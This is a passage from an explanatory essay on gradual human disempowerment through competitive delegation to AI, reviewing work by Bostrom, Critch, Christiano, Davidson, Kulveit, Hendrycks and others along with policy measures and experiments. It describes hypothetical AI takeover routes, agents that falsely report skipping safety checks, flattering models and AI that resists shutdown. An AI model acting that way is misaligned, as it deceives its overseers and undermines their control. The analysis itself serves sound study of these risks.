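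In his essay, Bostrom imagines human minds that run on computers and outsource more and more of their thinking to efficient software until nobody conscious is left. He argues that banning this outsourcing would be wasteful because it is the best way to do many tasks. He would instead tax it and subsidize the kinds of mind worth preserving. In freight, a 6% tax on bookings that no person approved would turn the average advantage of 5 points into a disadvantage of 1, but companies could still delegate the bookings on which AI saved them more than the tax.

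### Whether people would push back

Jedlička objects that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the risk worse. In these accounts, for instance, companies that profit from AI lobby for more of it, but nobody reacts to the harm strongly enough to slow it. He thinks this leaves out much of what historians and sociologists know about new technology. People strike, riot and vote, and countries with different institutions take different paths. He expects outcomes to differ between places, with delegation to AI stalling or reversing in some of them.

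Jedlička's historical examples are mixed evidence for this. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the early 1830s. He concedes that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. Parliament made machine-breaking a hanging offence in 1812, and the textile industry went on mechanizing. The Swing rioters did better. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé found that threshing machines did not return on the old scale.

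Resistance to AI has already begun. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won limits on how studios could use AI. Jedlička thinks workers who lose their jobs to AI may organize more effectively than earlier groups did, because many are highly skilled professionals. A public campaign called Team Human demands an international agreement to slow AI down (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

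People may also react before the harm arrives. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an abrupt social change that people bring about because they expect superhuman AI, whether or not anyone ever builds it. A freight manager who delegates to AI because she expects her rivals to is acting on a forecast, as is a voter who supports a ban because she expects to lose her job. Predictions of gradual disempowerment could therefore help prevent it.

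Jedlička does not estimate how likely any of this is. He acknowledges that a government might crush a revolt and emerge stronger, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest breaks out. His critique shows that the fourth premise needs an argument, not that it is false.

### Whether regulators would hold out

More than a year before Jedlička's critique, Kulveit and colleagues considered the hope that the economy, culture and the state would keep one another in check, so he goes too far in saying that they do not account for feedback that would slow the process. They argued that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both public policy and attitudes to smoking.

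"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that a remedy in one area can create a weakness in another. Suppose AI does most paid work and the state taxes AI profits to support everyone. People then have an income, but the state no longer needs their taxes and can threaten to stop the payments. They now depend on the state for the protection the economy used to give them, and the state has its own reasons to delegate to AI.

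For similar reasons, Kulveit and colleagues expect mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue to be mostly "stopgaps". The more a rule reduces a company's profit, the more the company gains by getting around it. The first freight broker could spend up to $5 million a year on lawyers and lobbyists and still make more money if that got the law repealed.

If governments, companies and the public can weaken one another, they can also strengthen one another, so this argument does not establish which will happen. In the scenario, weakening prevails because organizations that delegate grow richer while strikes and withheld taxes lose their force. Resistance is therefore likely to be most effective early, when there may be the least visible harm.

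*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) simulates a similar process in governments that use AI more capable than people. Without safeguards, people's capacity to govern falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. With procedures for challenging AI decisions and guaranteed attention to important problems, this takes 25 to 35 years. These numbers come from the model's assumptions and are not evidence about real governments. In the simulation, the safeguards delay this loss by at least several years, which a government could use to adopt the stronger measures Sahoo favours, such as reserving some decisions for people.

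### A restraint that held and one that failed

CFCs, chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the ozone layer. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and American producers then complained that further rules at home would help their foreign rivals. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed regulation for years. In 1986 it began to support international limits, which would also apply to its competitors and create a market for the substitutes it was developing.

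Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of ozone-depleting chemicals and to restrict trade in them with countries that stayed out of the treaty. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and countries have phased out nearly 99% of the ozone-depleting chemicals that the treaty bans.

This case mostly supports Jedlička. Scientists warned of the danger, many shoppers gave up spray cans, and governments acted before the worst damage occurred. The industry used its political power to delay regulation, as Kulveit and colleagues would expect, but DuPont came to support regulation once it could profit from a common rule.

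Delegation to AI would be harder to restrain in this way than CFC production was. Relatively few factories made CFCs, and officials could count the tonnes they produced. Delegation would be harder to measure, because a manager can keep signing every form after an AI has taken over her decisions. DuPont also had a substitute to sell, whereas a freight company that keeps its managers can offer only their judgement.

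In 1998 Brooksley Born, who chaired the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether it should regulate over-the-counter derivatives, private contracts with which banks and others bet on, or insure against, events such as defaults. The treasury secretary and the chairman of the Federal Reserve opposed her. In 1999 a group of senior officials warned that legal uncertainty could drive the business abroad, and in 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

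The official inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis called that law a key turning point on the way to the crash (*The Financial Crisis Inquiry Report*, 2011). It also found that the financial industry spent $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' account well, although some of the officials probably opposed regulation because they believed that markets would manage the risk.

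Congress reversed course in 2010 and brought most of these contracts under regulation. This supports Jedlička's argument that gradual scenarios leave out such reactions. But Congress acted only after a crash in which millions of people lost their jobs, and voters still had the power to demand a response. People who lose influence gradually may never have such an obvious moment to react to, and by the time they react, they may have less power to change anything.

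### Whether anything short of global coordination can work

The officials who feared losing business to other countries faced the problem at the centre of Bostrom's essay. A country can change what competition rewards within its borders, but if its rules reduce its productivity, competing countries that prioritize only productivity will outgrow it. Governments that foresee this may drop their rules long before they fall behind.

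Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could control harmful selection in the long run. Because a singleton has no outside competitors, it can adopt rules that make it less productive without being displaced. The term covers a world government, a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a universally shared moral code with provisions for its own enforcement. His later essay *What is a Singleton?* adds that a singleton could prevent arms races, which are costly even if they never lead to war.

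The argument is strongest for armies, because no country can make its rivals' armies follow its rules. It is weaker for freight, because a country could apply the liability law to every load picked up there, so foreign brokers would face the same cost. If the law applied only to brokers based in the country, customers could switch to a foreign one. The Montreal Protocol worked partly by limiting trade with non-members, and it falls far short of a singleton, since it covers one group of chemicals and any member may leave. But giving up CFCs cost little compared with the growth a country might sacrifice by keeping people in charge of its whole economy.

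Selection among states is slow, so the more immediate threat to such rules is fear of rivals, as it was with derivatives.

Bostrom admits that creating a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. This matters for gradual disempowerment because people would depend on a single institution to protect their influence and would have nowhere to turn if it stopped doing so. Competition offers some protection against that. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and the company, credits commercial competition with giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. So the rivalry that pushes companies to delegate may also keep any one of them from taking over.

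### What exists now

A few laws already restrict delegating authority to AI, but only for particular decisions. Most of the agreements and proposals of late 2026 are voluntary or unfinished, and most concern how companies build AI rather than what users delegate to it.

| Measure | Binding? | Does it limit delegation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU data-protection law | Yes | Yes, for important decisions about individuals |
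| California's law on health insurers | Yes | Yes, for refusing treatment |
| Oversight duties in the EU's AI Act | Yes, once they apply | Yes, for high-risk uses |
| White House Accord | No | No |
| US–China statements | No | Possibly, for military decisions |
| Manchester Compact | No, only a proposal | Possibly |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | No, only a proposal | No |

Since 2018, EU law has given people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. The ruling makes it harder for a company to comply by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Since 2025, California has required a doctor or other qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer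 refuses treatment as medically unnecessary. Neither law would affect the price one company quotes another for moving freight.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and override AI in high-risk uses such as hiring. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months, as part of a package to reduce burdens on business. This lends some support to Kulveit and colleagues, because competitive pressure was affecting the rule before it took effect.

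In the United States, six AI companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it mentions possible future laws only vaguely. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to set minimum internal standards and aims to have held a board-level review. The companies have set no date for the auditors to finish. An auditor could find a model safe and would have no reason to check whether a freight company had let it take over pricing.

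The American and Chinese governments have discussed human control of AI directly. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in November, China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reported that no written statement after the talks included that agreement. An agreement between these two countries would remove much of the military pressure to delegate decisions to AI, and few leaders would have to sign it. But without a written text or inspections, neither army has much reason to trust the other.

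The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Prime Minister Andy Burnham plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. Whether the compact would limit delegation depends on how governments interpret "human oversight", since they could apply the term to a manager who has three seconds to review each booking.

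Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with companies needing suitable safeguards before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as a shared measure (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better.

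Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expects such a limit to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks and can make it more capable without improving its predictions of text. Similarly, after the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, the navies it bound competed to build large cruisers.

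Even with a perfect measure, a freight company could hand every decision to a model below the limit. The limit would affect delegation only indirectly, by restricting how much a company could gain from a more capable model.

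## Whether delegation chosen by competition costs people their influence

If a freight company let AI make every decision, but the AI paid the owners the profits and stopped when they told it to, the owners would lose little influence. Competition might push every company towards full delegation and still leave people able to get what they want. The fifth premise, that what a company delegates is human control, therefore needs its own argument.

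### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which Andrew Critch wrote in 2021, tells a story about how people could lose out. Software firms sell assistants that recommend more profitable decisions, and managers soon let the software run their staff directly. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade with each other because they can close deals faster that way. They form a network that Critch calls the production web, and eventually they need nothing from anyone outside it.

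The web sells people so many cheap goods that nobody can prove in court that it harms them. But its software pursues whatever its developers happened to reward when training it in productive business practices. Board members can no longer tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time people are sure something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies use up or destroy resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, until people die out.

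Critch then varies the details of the story, but the ending stays the same. In one variant, engineers automate their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up with the web, whereas in the original the web stopped using banks. He calls what happens in these stories a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that recovers from disturbances and continues whichever agents carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, she catches up, and the group arrives no matter who walks in front. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave the group.

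In the story, competitive pressure keeps the process on course much as a thermostat keeps a room warm. Critch therefore wants to reduce that pressure as well as make individual AI systems care about people. But a robust process can also end well, as in his example of walkers who want dinner and get it.

His story resembles an earlier one in *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 Slate Star Codex essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. Alexander imagines one company that makes mining robots from steel and another that uses the robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other and expand forever without a human customer. He doubts that such a loop would form except by accident, because the first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to those companies, and so on. By the same reasoning, people should remain the "stockholders of last resort". He worries more about small errors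 that add up. If a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer's aims differ slightly from those of the layer it serves, the mine may end up producing things that are no use to anyone.

### An automated company that still serves its shareholders

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in the comments on Critch's essay why any company would maximize production if its AI was aligned with its shareholders. An aligned company can automate as fully as a misaligned one, close deals as fast and invest nearly as much, but it uses the proceeds differently. Competition explains why companies automate, but not why their shareholders would end up with nothing. If they do, Christiano argued, their AI must have been misaligned, so the best remedy is better alignment.

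A company that never pays its owners anything does have one advantage, which is that it can reinvest everything. Christiano thought this was too small to matter. Suppose most investors reinvest 99% of their income, one group reinvests 95%, and wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested. By the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the group's share of it has fallen to

10,000^(95/99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

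of what it was. (Christiano's own rough figure was about half.) At 3% growth a year, this would take more than 300 years, which would leave people a long time to respond.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that a slight mismatch can matter a great deal when it affects many decisions, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. He described an AI chief executive that at first meets regularly with its board. The board finds the meetings slow the company down and tells the AI to act without them. The AI warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but none wants to stop first. Because the AI has followed its instructions throughout, Critch attributed the loss of control to the companies' failure to strike a bargain.

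Christiano considered this AI a standard case of misalignment, because it keeps its board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants. An aligned AI could act quickly and still hand back the owners' property when they asked.

They were disagreeing partly about a word, but also about a factual question, which is how much supervision an AI needs. Suppose the freight company's owners would rather lose a load than have a driver go without sleep. If the AI can work this out without being told, the owners lose little by cancelling the meetings. If it learns their preferences only in meetings, competition gives them a reason to stop teaching it.

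Another commenter, Carl Shulman, pointed out that governments would also have to miss the danger. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China together produced roughly 40% of the world's output, and he expected honest AI advisers to tell their leaders that unregulated competition was going to kill them. He thought reasonably good alignment of individual systems would remove most of the risk. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance this century that rival cultures would gradually give up control until people went extinct, and at most about a 3% chance that a single system would take over.

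### Copying whatever works

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) named the idea that people with aligned AI can keep up with unaligned AI. The assumption is that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size can use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", which they can later use for whatever they turn out to want.

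The name comes from an argument about games in which an extra move can never hurt. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy herself. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

Suppose a freight company with no human owners wins customers by quoting prices in seconds and reinvesting its profits. A company owned by people can do the same if it has an equally good AI that is aligned with them. Both companies then have the same growth factor, so under the replicator rule their shares of the industry don't change. If people own 90% of the industry at the start, they still own 90% later.

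This can fail in several ways. Most obviously, aligned AI may not exist or may cost more to run. If the owners have to spend 5% of revenue checking their AI, they are no longer copying the rival's strategy.

People may also fail to recognize a strategy worth copying. In the comments on Christiano's essay, the researcher Wei Dai argued that an AI that defers to its user will also follow her mistaken instructions. If a rival's strategy is too subtle for her to understand, she may forbid her AI to use it. Christiano answered that she could give a broader instruction, such as to make money and keep her in control of it. This would help her compete, but she would then depend on the AI's judgement of what keeping her in control means.

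Some people care little about influence in the distant future, so they will spend their wealth, while an AI that cares only about the future will save. Christiano regarded this as a one-time loss, although Dai thought it could be large. Christiano also described another failure, in which people hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

Finally, copying the other side's strategy works less well when both sides can lose. Suppose people and a group of unaligned AI systems are equally strong, and either side can start a war that has a 40% chance of ruining both and a 60% chance of giving the attacker complete control. If nobody attacks, each side has a 50% chance of ending up in control.

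The AI systems value control at 10 and everything else at 0. Attacking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to them and peace is worth 5, so they will attack. People also value control at 10 and ruin at 0, but they value life under the AI systems at 7. Attacking first is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to them, waiting for the attack is worth 0.6 × 7 = 4.2, and surrendering is worth 7, so people surrender despite being just as strong, because they have more to lose.

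Even when the assumption holds, people only keep the shares they start with. A purchasing clerk who owns nothing but her labour can't keep her influence by copying an investor's strategy, since she has nothing to invest.

### Who receives the income

Tom Davidson made the most detailed case against the fifth premise in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his rough notes from 2025 responding to Kulveit and colleagues. He agreed that people would stop earning wages, but pointed out that somebody would still own the companies, data centres and robots. If AI systems aren't paid, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems are paid, competition between cheaply copied workers could push their wages down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more than that, governments could tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people.

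Davidson also saw no reason for competition to favour AI systems that own capital. An owner can let her AI work unsupervised and still keep what it earns. The freight company that lets AI set prices may well outgrow one that doesn't, but it gains nothing by also letting the AI keep the money. This is a serious objection, because the second premise, that delegating more gives a competitive advantage, is about who makes decisions, not who benefits from them.

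In the comments, Kulveit pointed to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024), which compares people who own an AI economy to the landowners of Europe before the Industrial Revolution. The landowners held most of the capital and political power, yet lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years. The highest returns came from new kinds of capital, such as factories and railways. Landowners couldn't buy a share of every business, partly because many new firms grew from small loans and needed little other outside money.

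If newcomers capture a fraction c of the economy in each round of growth, the original owners' share after n rounds is (1 − c)ⁿ. Their share halves after 69 rounds if c is 1%, and after seven if c is 10%.

A weakness of the comparison is that those who overtook the landowners were also people. For humanity as a whole to lose its share, AI systems would have to own what they captured. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* concedes that companies have little direct economic reason to build AI that is independent of its owners, and expects such systems to come from mistakes, hostile people or gradual increases in autonomy. Without such systems, wealth would pass from existing owners to new human founders and investors.

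Its point about managers is harder to answer. Shareholders already know much less about a company than the people who run it, and an AI-run company could be far harder for them to understand. The freight company's owners might receive every dividend and still be unable to change how the company treats drivers. But they could spend the dividends however they liked, which is also a form of influence.

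In comments on Davidson's notes, Kulveit also argues that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that a tax on AI helps people only if the state passes the money on to them. Davidson asked why this dependence on the state would matter more than it does now. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve.

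Most people own little capital. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that full automation would make inequality grow without limit unless governments redistributed wealth. Today capital and labour need each other, since an extra hammer is of little use without someone to swing it. Robots would end capital's dependence on labour, and the descendants of today's most patient and sophisticated AI investors would end up with nearly everything. Ordinary savers might not be able to buy in. One of the co-authors noted in 2025 that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

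*By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that societies have less reason to care about people whose labour they don't need, and that those who already hold power become more effective and harder to displace. This would weaken the implicit alignment of institutions even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

### Whether a few dozen leaders would let it happen

Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence this way, but he doubts that everyone would. By his count, a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the most powerful countries. If researchers have solved alignment, these people can ask a truthful AI what competition will lead to. They don't want to lose power, and they deal with each other repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep. He finds it hard to see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of AI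 companies would all end up powerless.

Davidson concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with power concentrated among some people. He guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though alignment is solved are about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He also questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all, since a well-aligned AI could be wiser and less selfish than the people it replaced, and could give them more effective control over their situation.

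To test his own view, Davidson wrote the best opposing case he could. It begins with about 20 leading AI developers, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of companies that adapt AI for customers. Their AI systems don't seek power, but they pursue their own aims when they can get away with it. Anyone who wants to compete has to use these systems. In the extreme case, the systems give their owner a tiny benefit while directing more than 99% of the resources to their own aims.

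Some people accept delegation because they come to believe that the AI systems' aims are as good as their own, and others because they stop caring what happens in 20 years. Those who object use less AI and start fewer companies, so they lose influence. Hundreds of officials and executives would have to agree on a response, and they distrust each other. One country's AI can't verify that another country's AI will keep a promise without inspecting its code and training data, which the other country won't allow because the inspection might reveal secrets.

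Davidson thought this was coherent but considered changes on such a scale unlikely. It also requires AI to stay somewhat misaligned for a long time. Companies could set millions of AIs to work on alignment research, and he expected them to make AI steadily more aligned, unless they were so misaligned that they sabotaged the work or had no motive to help, in which case they would make little progress.

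He then tried to make the case assuming alignment is solved. In his scenario, developers know how to build truthful AI but don't sell it, because customers prefer flattery and a truthful AI would criticize the developers. The companies deceive themselves about this too, so even their executives get no warning. A minority insists on the truth and keeps its share of the world's wealth by copying successful strategies, but it holds less than 1% of that wealth and is outvoted by everyone else.

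Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs or actions, which gives this version some support. Davidson found the argument more convincing than he had expected, but he still thought it a smaller threat because employees would want truthful AI for themselves and AI has to be truthful wherever people can check what it says.

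Kulveit doubts that the few dozen leaders have the power that Davidson attributes to them. He replied that the person at the top of a state or large corporation is often more its servant than its master. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has little say in how the government uses it. Kulveit expects institutions to use AI that serves the institution itself. If the American government's AI serves the government as a whole, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes, but if it serves the president personally, the country moves towards dictatorship.

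Another commenter objected that British kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up most of their remaining power with those examples in mind. Davidson likewise asked why officials wouldn't notice what was happening and change the AI's goals. Kulveit's example shows that rulers can keep their titles after losing their power, but it is weak evidence that leaders would fail to notice the loss.

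Leaders might notice their loss of influence and accept it. Another co-author suggested a bargain in which a leader stays rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which her AI takes over and does as it pleases. If enough leaders agreed, others would have to follow to keep up. Leaders would only need to value the next century much more than what follows. Davidson replied that a leader could hand over to an AI that represented her interests, so the bargain is tempting only if an AI with other aims gives her a bigger advantage in the meantime.

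### A representative for everyone

If the problem is that ordinary people have less capable help than institutions, one remedy would be to give each person an AI representative. Kulveit (2025) argues in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* that this would help somewhat but not enough, because companies and states would also have representatives and could pay for stronger ones.

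He illustrates this with a lawsuit against a large company. The company can already afford better lawyers, but they think with human brains, so a clever opponent has a chance. That chance may disappear once each side's intelligence depends on how much computing power it can buy.

Companies would also gain more from the switch to AI than people would, because human brains suit individuals much better than corporations. A corporation has to spread its thinking across many employees, who misunderstand each other and have interests of their own. Its AI systems could share everything and work towards the same end, while the AI representatives of a million citizens would work for a million people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that people also need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful.

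An experiment supports his point about unequal representatives. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings without consulting them. In two of the market's four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, or by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the four runs, Opus got an average of $2.68 more than Haiku when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying. The average price was about $20. Participants didn't seem to notice the difference, rating the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was perfectly fair.

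Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference to the prices it got, so participants couldn't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions. If a freight company had the stronger agent in every deal, it could overcharge thousands of small customers by about an eighth without many complaints. But the agents in this experiment represented individual colleagues, so the results don't show whether companies would coordinate better than citizens. A government could narrow the gap in model quality by paying for better models, much as it pays for legal aid.

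The economist Tyler Cowen is less worried about unequal power. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, on Marginal Revolution, he observes that an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against her, but societies rarely unite to exploit anyone because their members don't collude well enough. He expects AI systems to have the same trouble colluding, particularly across borders, and asks when people were ever in control.

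His argument works well against a scenario in which AI systems conspire, but Kulveit and colleagues describe one that doesn't require a conspiracy. A thousand freight companies can each dismiss their purchasing clerks without consulting each other, and the clerks still lose their wages. Competition between the companies would protect customers better than it protects clerks, because the companies still want customers' money.

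### Who loses in each version

| Version | Workers | Citizens | Owners | Leaders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critch's production web | Lose | Lose | Lose | Lose |
| Aligned AI that serves its owners | Lose | Probably lose | Keep or gain | Keep or gain |
| Davidson's case with misaligned AI that doesn't seek power | Lose | Lose | Lose slowly | Lose slowly |
| Davidson's case with flattering AI | Lose | Lose | Most lose | Lose |
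| Kulveit's AI that serves institutions | Lose | Lose | Keep income, lose control | Keep office, lose control |

Workers lose influence in every version of the argument once companies can do without their labour, even if no AI is misaligned. Shareholders lose less influence than workers do.

The outcome for citizens is less certain because they can still vote after they stop earning. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* predicts that political power will outlast economic power and that governments will share some of the gains. If it is right, citizens will have some time to vote for taxes, public ownership or limits on delegation. How much time depends on how long the people who control the AI still need voters' consent.

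Owners and leaders also lose their influence only if something besides competition goes wrong. Their AI might pursue aims other than theirs, mislead them or become too complicated for them to direct, or they might willingly give up their power. Competition makes some of these more likely, as when a board cancels its meetings to save time, but it doesn't make them inevitable.

The fifth premise is therefore much stronger as a claim about most people than about everyone. To a former purchasing clerk with no savings, it may make little difference whether an AI or a few hundred shareholders control the freight industry. But if nobody can direct the AI, people have no one to persuade, whereas they can tax, persuade or outvote shareholders as long as the state still answers to its citizens. Shareholders may also choose to share what they have.

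## How markets select among AI models

Owners keep their influence only if their AI does what they want. Competition also affects whether it does, because companies choose which AI models to buy, and developers build the next models with those choices in mind.

Suppose two software vendors each sell freight companies an agent that shortlists three carriers every morning. The models behind both agents don't change while in use. Managers prefer the first vendor's shortlists, so that vendor gains customers, revenue and a record of which shortlists managers approved. It then trains a new version to produce more shortlists like the approved ones, and the second vendor copies what it can. A year of managers' choices has therefore shaped the next model that companies rent.

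This can happen much faster than selection among freight companies, because a company can change its software without anyone going out of business. If the ratio between the two vendors' market shares grows by 20% a month, the agent gaining share goes from 10% of the market to 90% in about two years. Retraining can be even faster, because one release can change the model for every customer.

### Why competition might favour selfish models

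Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this process will favour models that act against people's interests. He starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones (heredity), and some variants spread more than others (differential fitness). These conditions correspond to the first three premises about delegation, with models in place of companies.

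AI models meet all three conditions. Developers sell many different models, and customers adapt them to different jobs. New versions reuse the data, designs and training methods of old ones, so models inherit traits more reliably than firms do. When customers like a model, its use spreads and rivals imitate it. In a stricter version of the conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, a trait must also help cause the model's spread. If customers choose a flattering model only because it is cheap, the market is not selecting for flattery.

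Hendrycks calls a model selfish if its behaviour helps it spread at others' expense, whatever it intends. A model can spread by being useful or merely by seeming useful. When people can't tell whether an answer is true, training that rewards their approval favours answers they expected to hear. A model will also last longer if it is awkward to switch off. An agent told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told not to break it.

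Lewontin's conditions establish that some traits will spread, but not which ones. Hendrycks's definition of selfishness is also so broad that it covers a purchasing agent that puts a clerk out of work, even if the agent does exactly what its owner wants and stops when told to. Competition clearly favours models that are selfish in this sense, but showing that it favours models that deceive or resist control requires a separate argument.

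### Domesticated AI

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. Wild animals that look after themselves tend to leave more offspring. Domesticated animals reproduce only if a breeder lets them, and many breeds of dog are meek because breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so we can't predict from them which kind of animal will result.

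Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI domesticated. People decided to train and release GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by copying itself. If developers and their customers want obedient software, selection could favour docility even in a very competitive market.

They also argue that AI development is less Darwinian than biology because developers borrow from each other and sometimes replace whole designs. This mixing of lineages weakens natural selection. However, borrowing doesn't make a harmful trait less likely to spread. If flattery sells, a developer can copy it from a rival within months.

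Hendrycks had anticipated the comparison with breeding. He replied that developers are not free to breed AIs for whatever traits they like, since a developer that sacrifices sales for safety may lose to a competitor that does not. Boudry and Friederich respond that aviation became much safer while airlines competed. Passengers wanted safe flights, regulators set standards, and careless airlines lost money. Pan Am's security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for instance, led to legal settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy.

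They admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft because it has so many uses and engineers understand so little of how it works. They also don't equate "domesticated" with "safe", because some breeders want vicious dogs and an army may want lethal AI.

Much of this disagreement turns on what buyers can observe. Darwin, in a passage that Boudry and Friederich quote, wrote that people can select only on "external and visible characters". A plane crash is visible, but many of an AI agent's faults are not. Suppose a purchasing agent can make each load look $20 cheaper by skipping a safety check on the carrier and reporting that it did the check. Customers who find out mark the agent down as if it had cost them $500. If they find out about one load in 100, then

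apparent advantage of cheating = 20 − 0.01 × 500 = $15 per load

and training on customers' choices favours cheating. If they find out about one load in ten, cheating has a disadvantage of $30, and the same training favours honesty. The two effects balance at one load in 25.

An AI that understands how people select it might also hide its faults deliberately. Boudry and Friederich respond that it would already need selfish aims to do this, so selection would not explain where those aims came from. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but the purchasing agent does not need selfish aims to skip checks. Training can favour skipping them because customers rarely find out.

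Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision might well come to seek dominance and resist being switched off, if they copied themselves as computer viruses do and competed for computing power and money over many generations. They compare this to domestic animals going feral. The line between domesticated and feral could blur before AI systems reproduce on their own, because developers are handing a growing share of AI research to AI. AI might make most of the decisions that shape a release, even if people still approve it.

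### Models trained to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train models on an audience's choices. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign messages for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o mini, then played 20 people with different personalities, who each said what they thought of the two versions and chose one.

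The researchers trained the models in two ways. The simpler method trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. The other, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience's comments. Each task used 1,024 training examples, so the audience's choices alone supplied up to 1,024 bits of information about what wins, while a firm's bankruptcy supplies only a few.

Training usually helped the models compete. After text feedback, Llama won 55.9% of sales contests against its untrained version, and Qwen won 57.5% of social media contests. El and Zou then had GPT-4o check new messages for five kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives the share that GPT-4o flagged before training and after text feedback.

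| Misbehaviour | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populism in campaign messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
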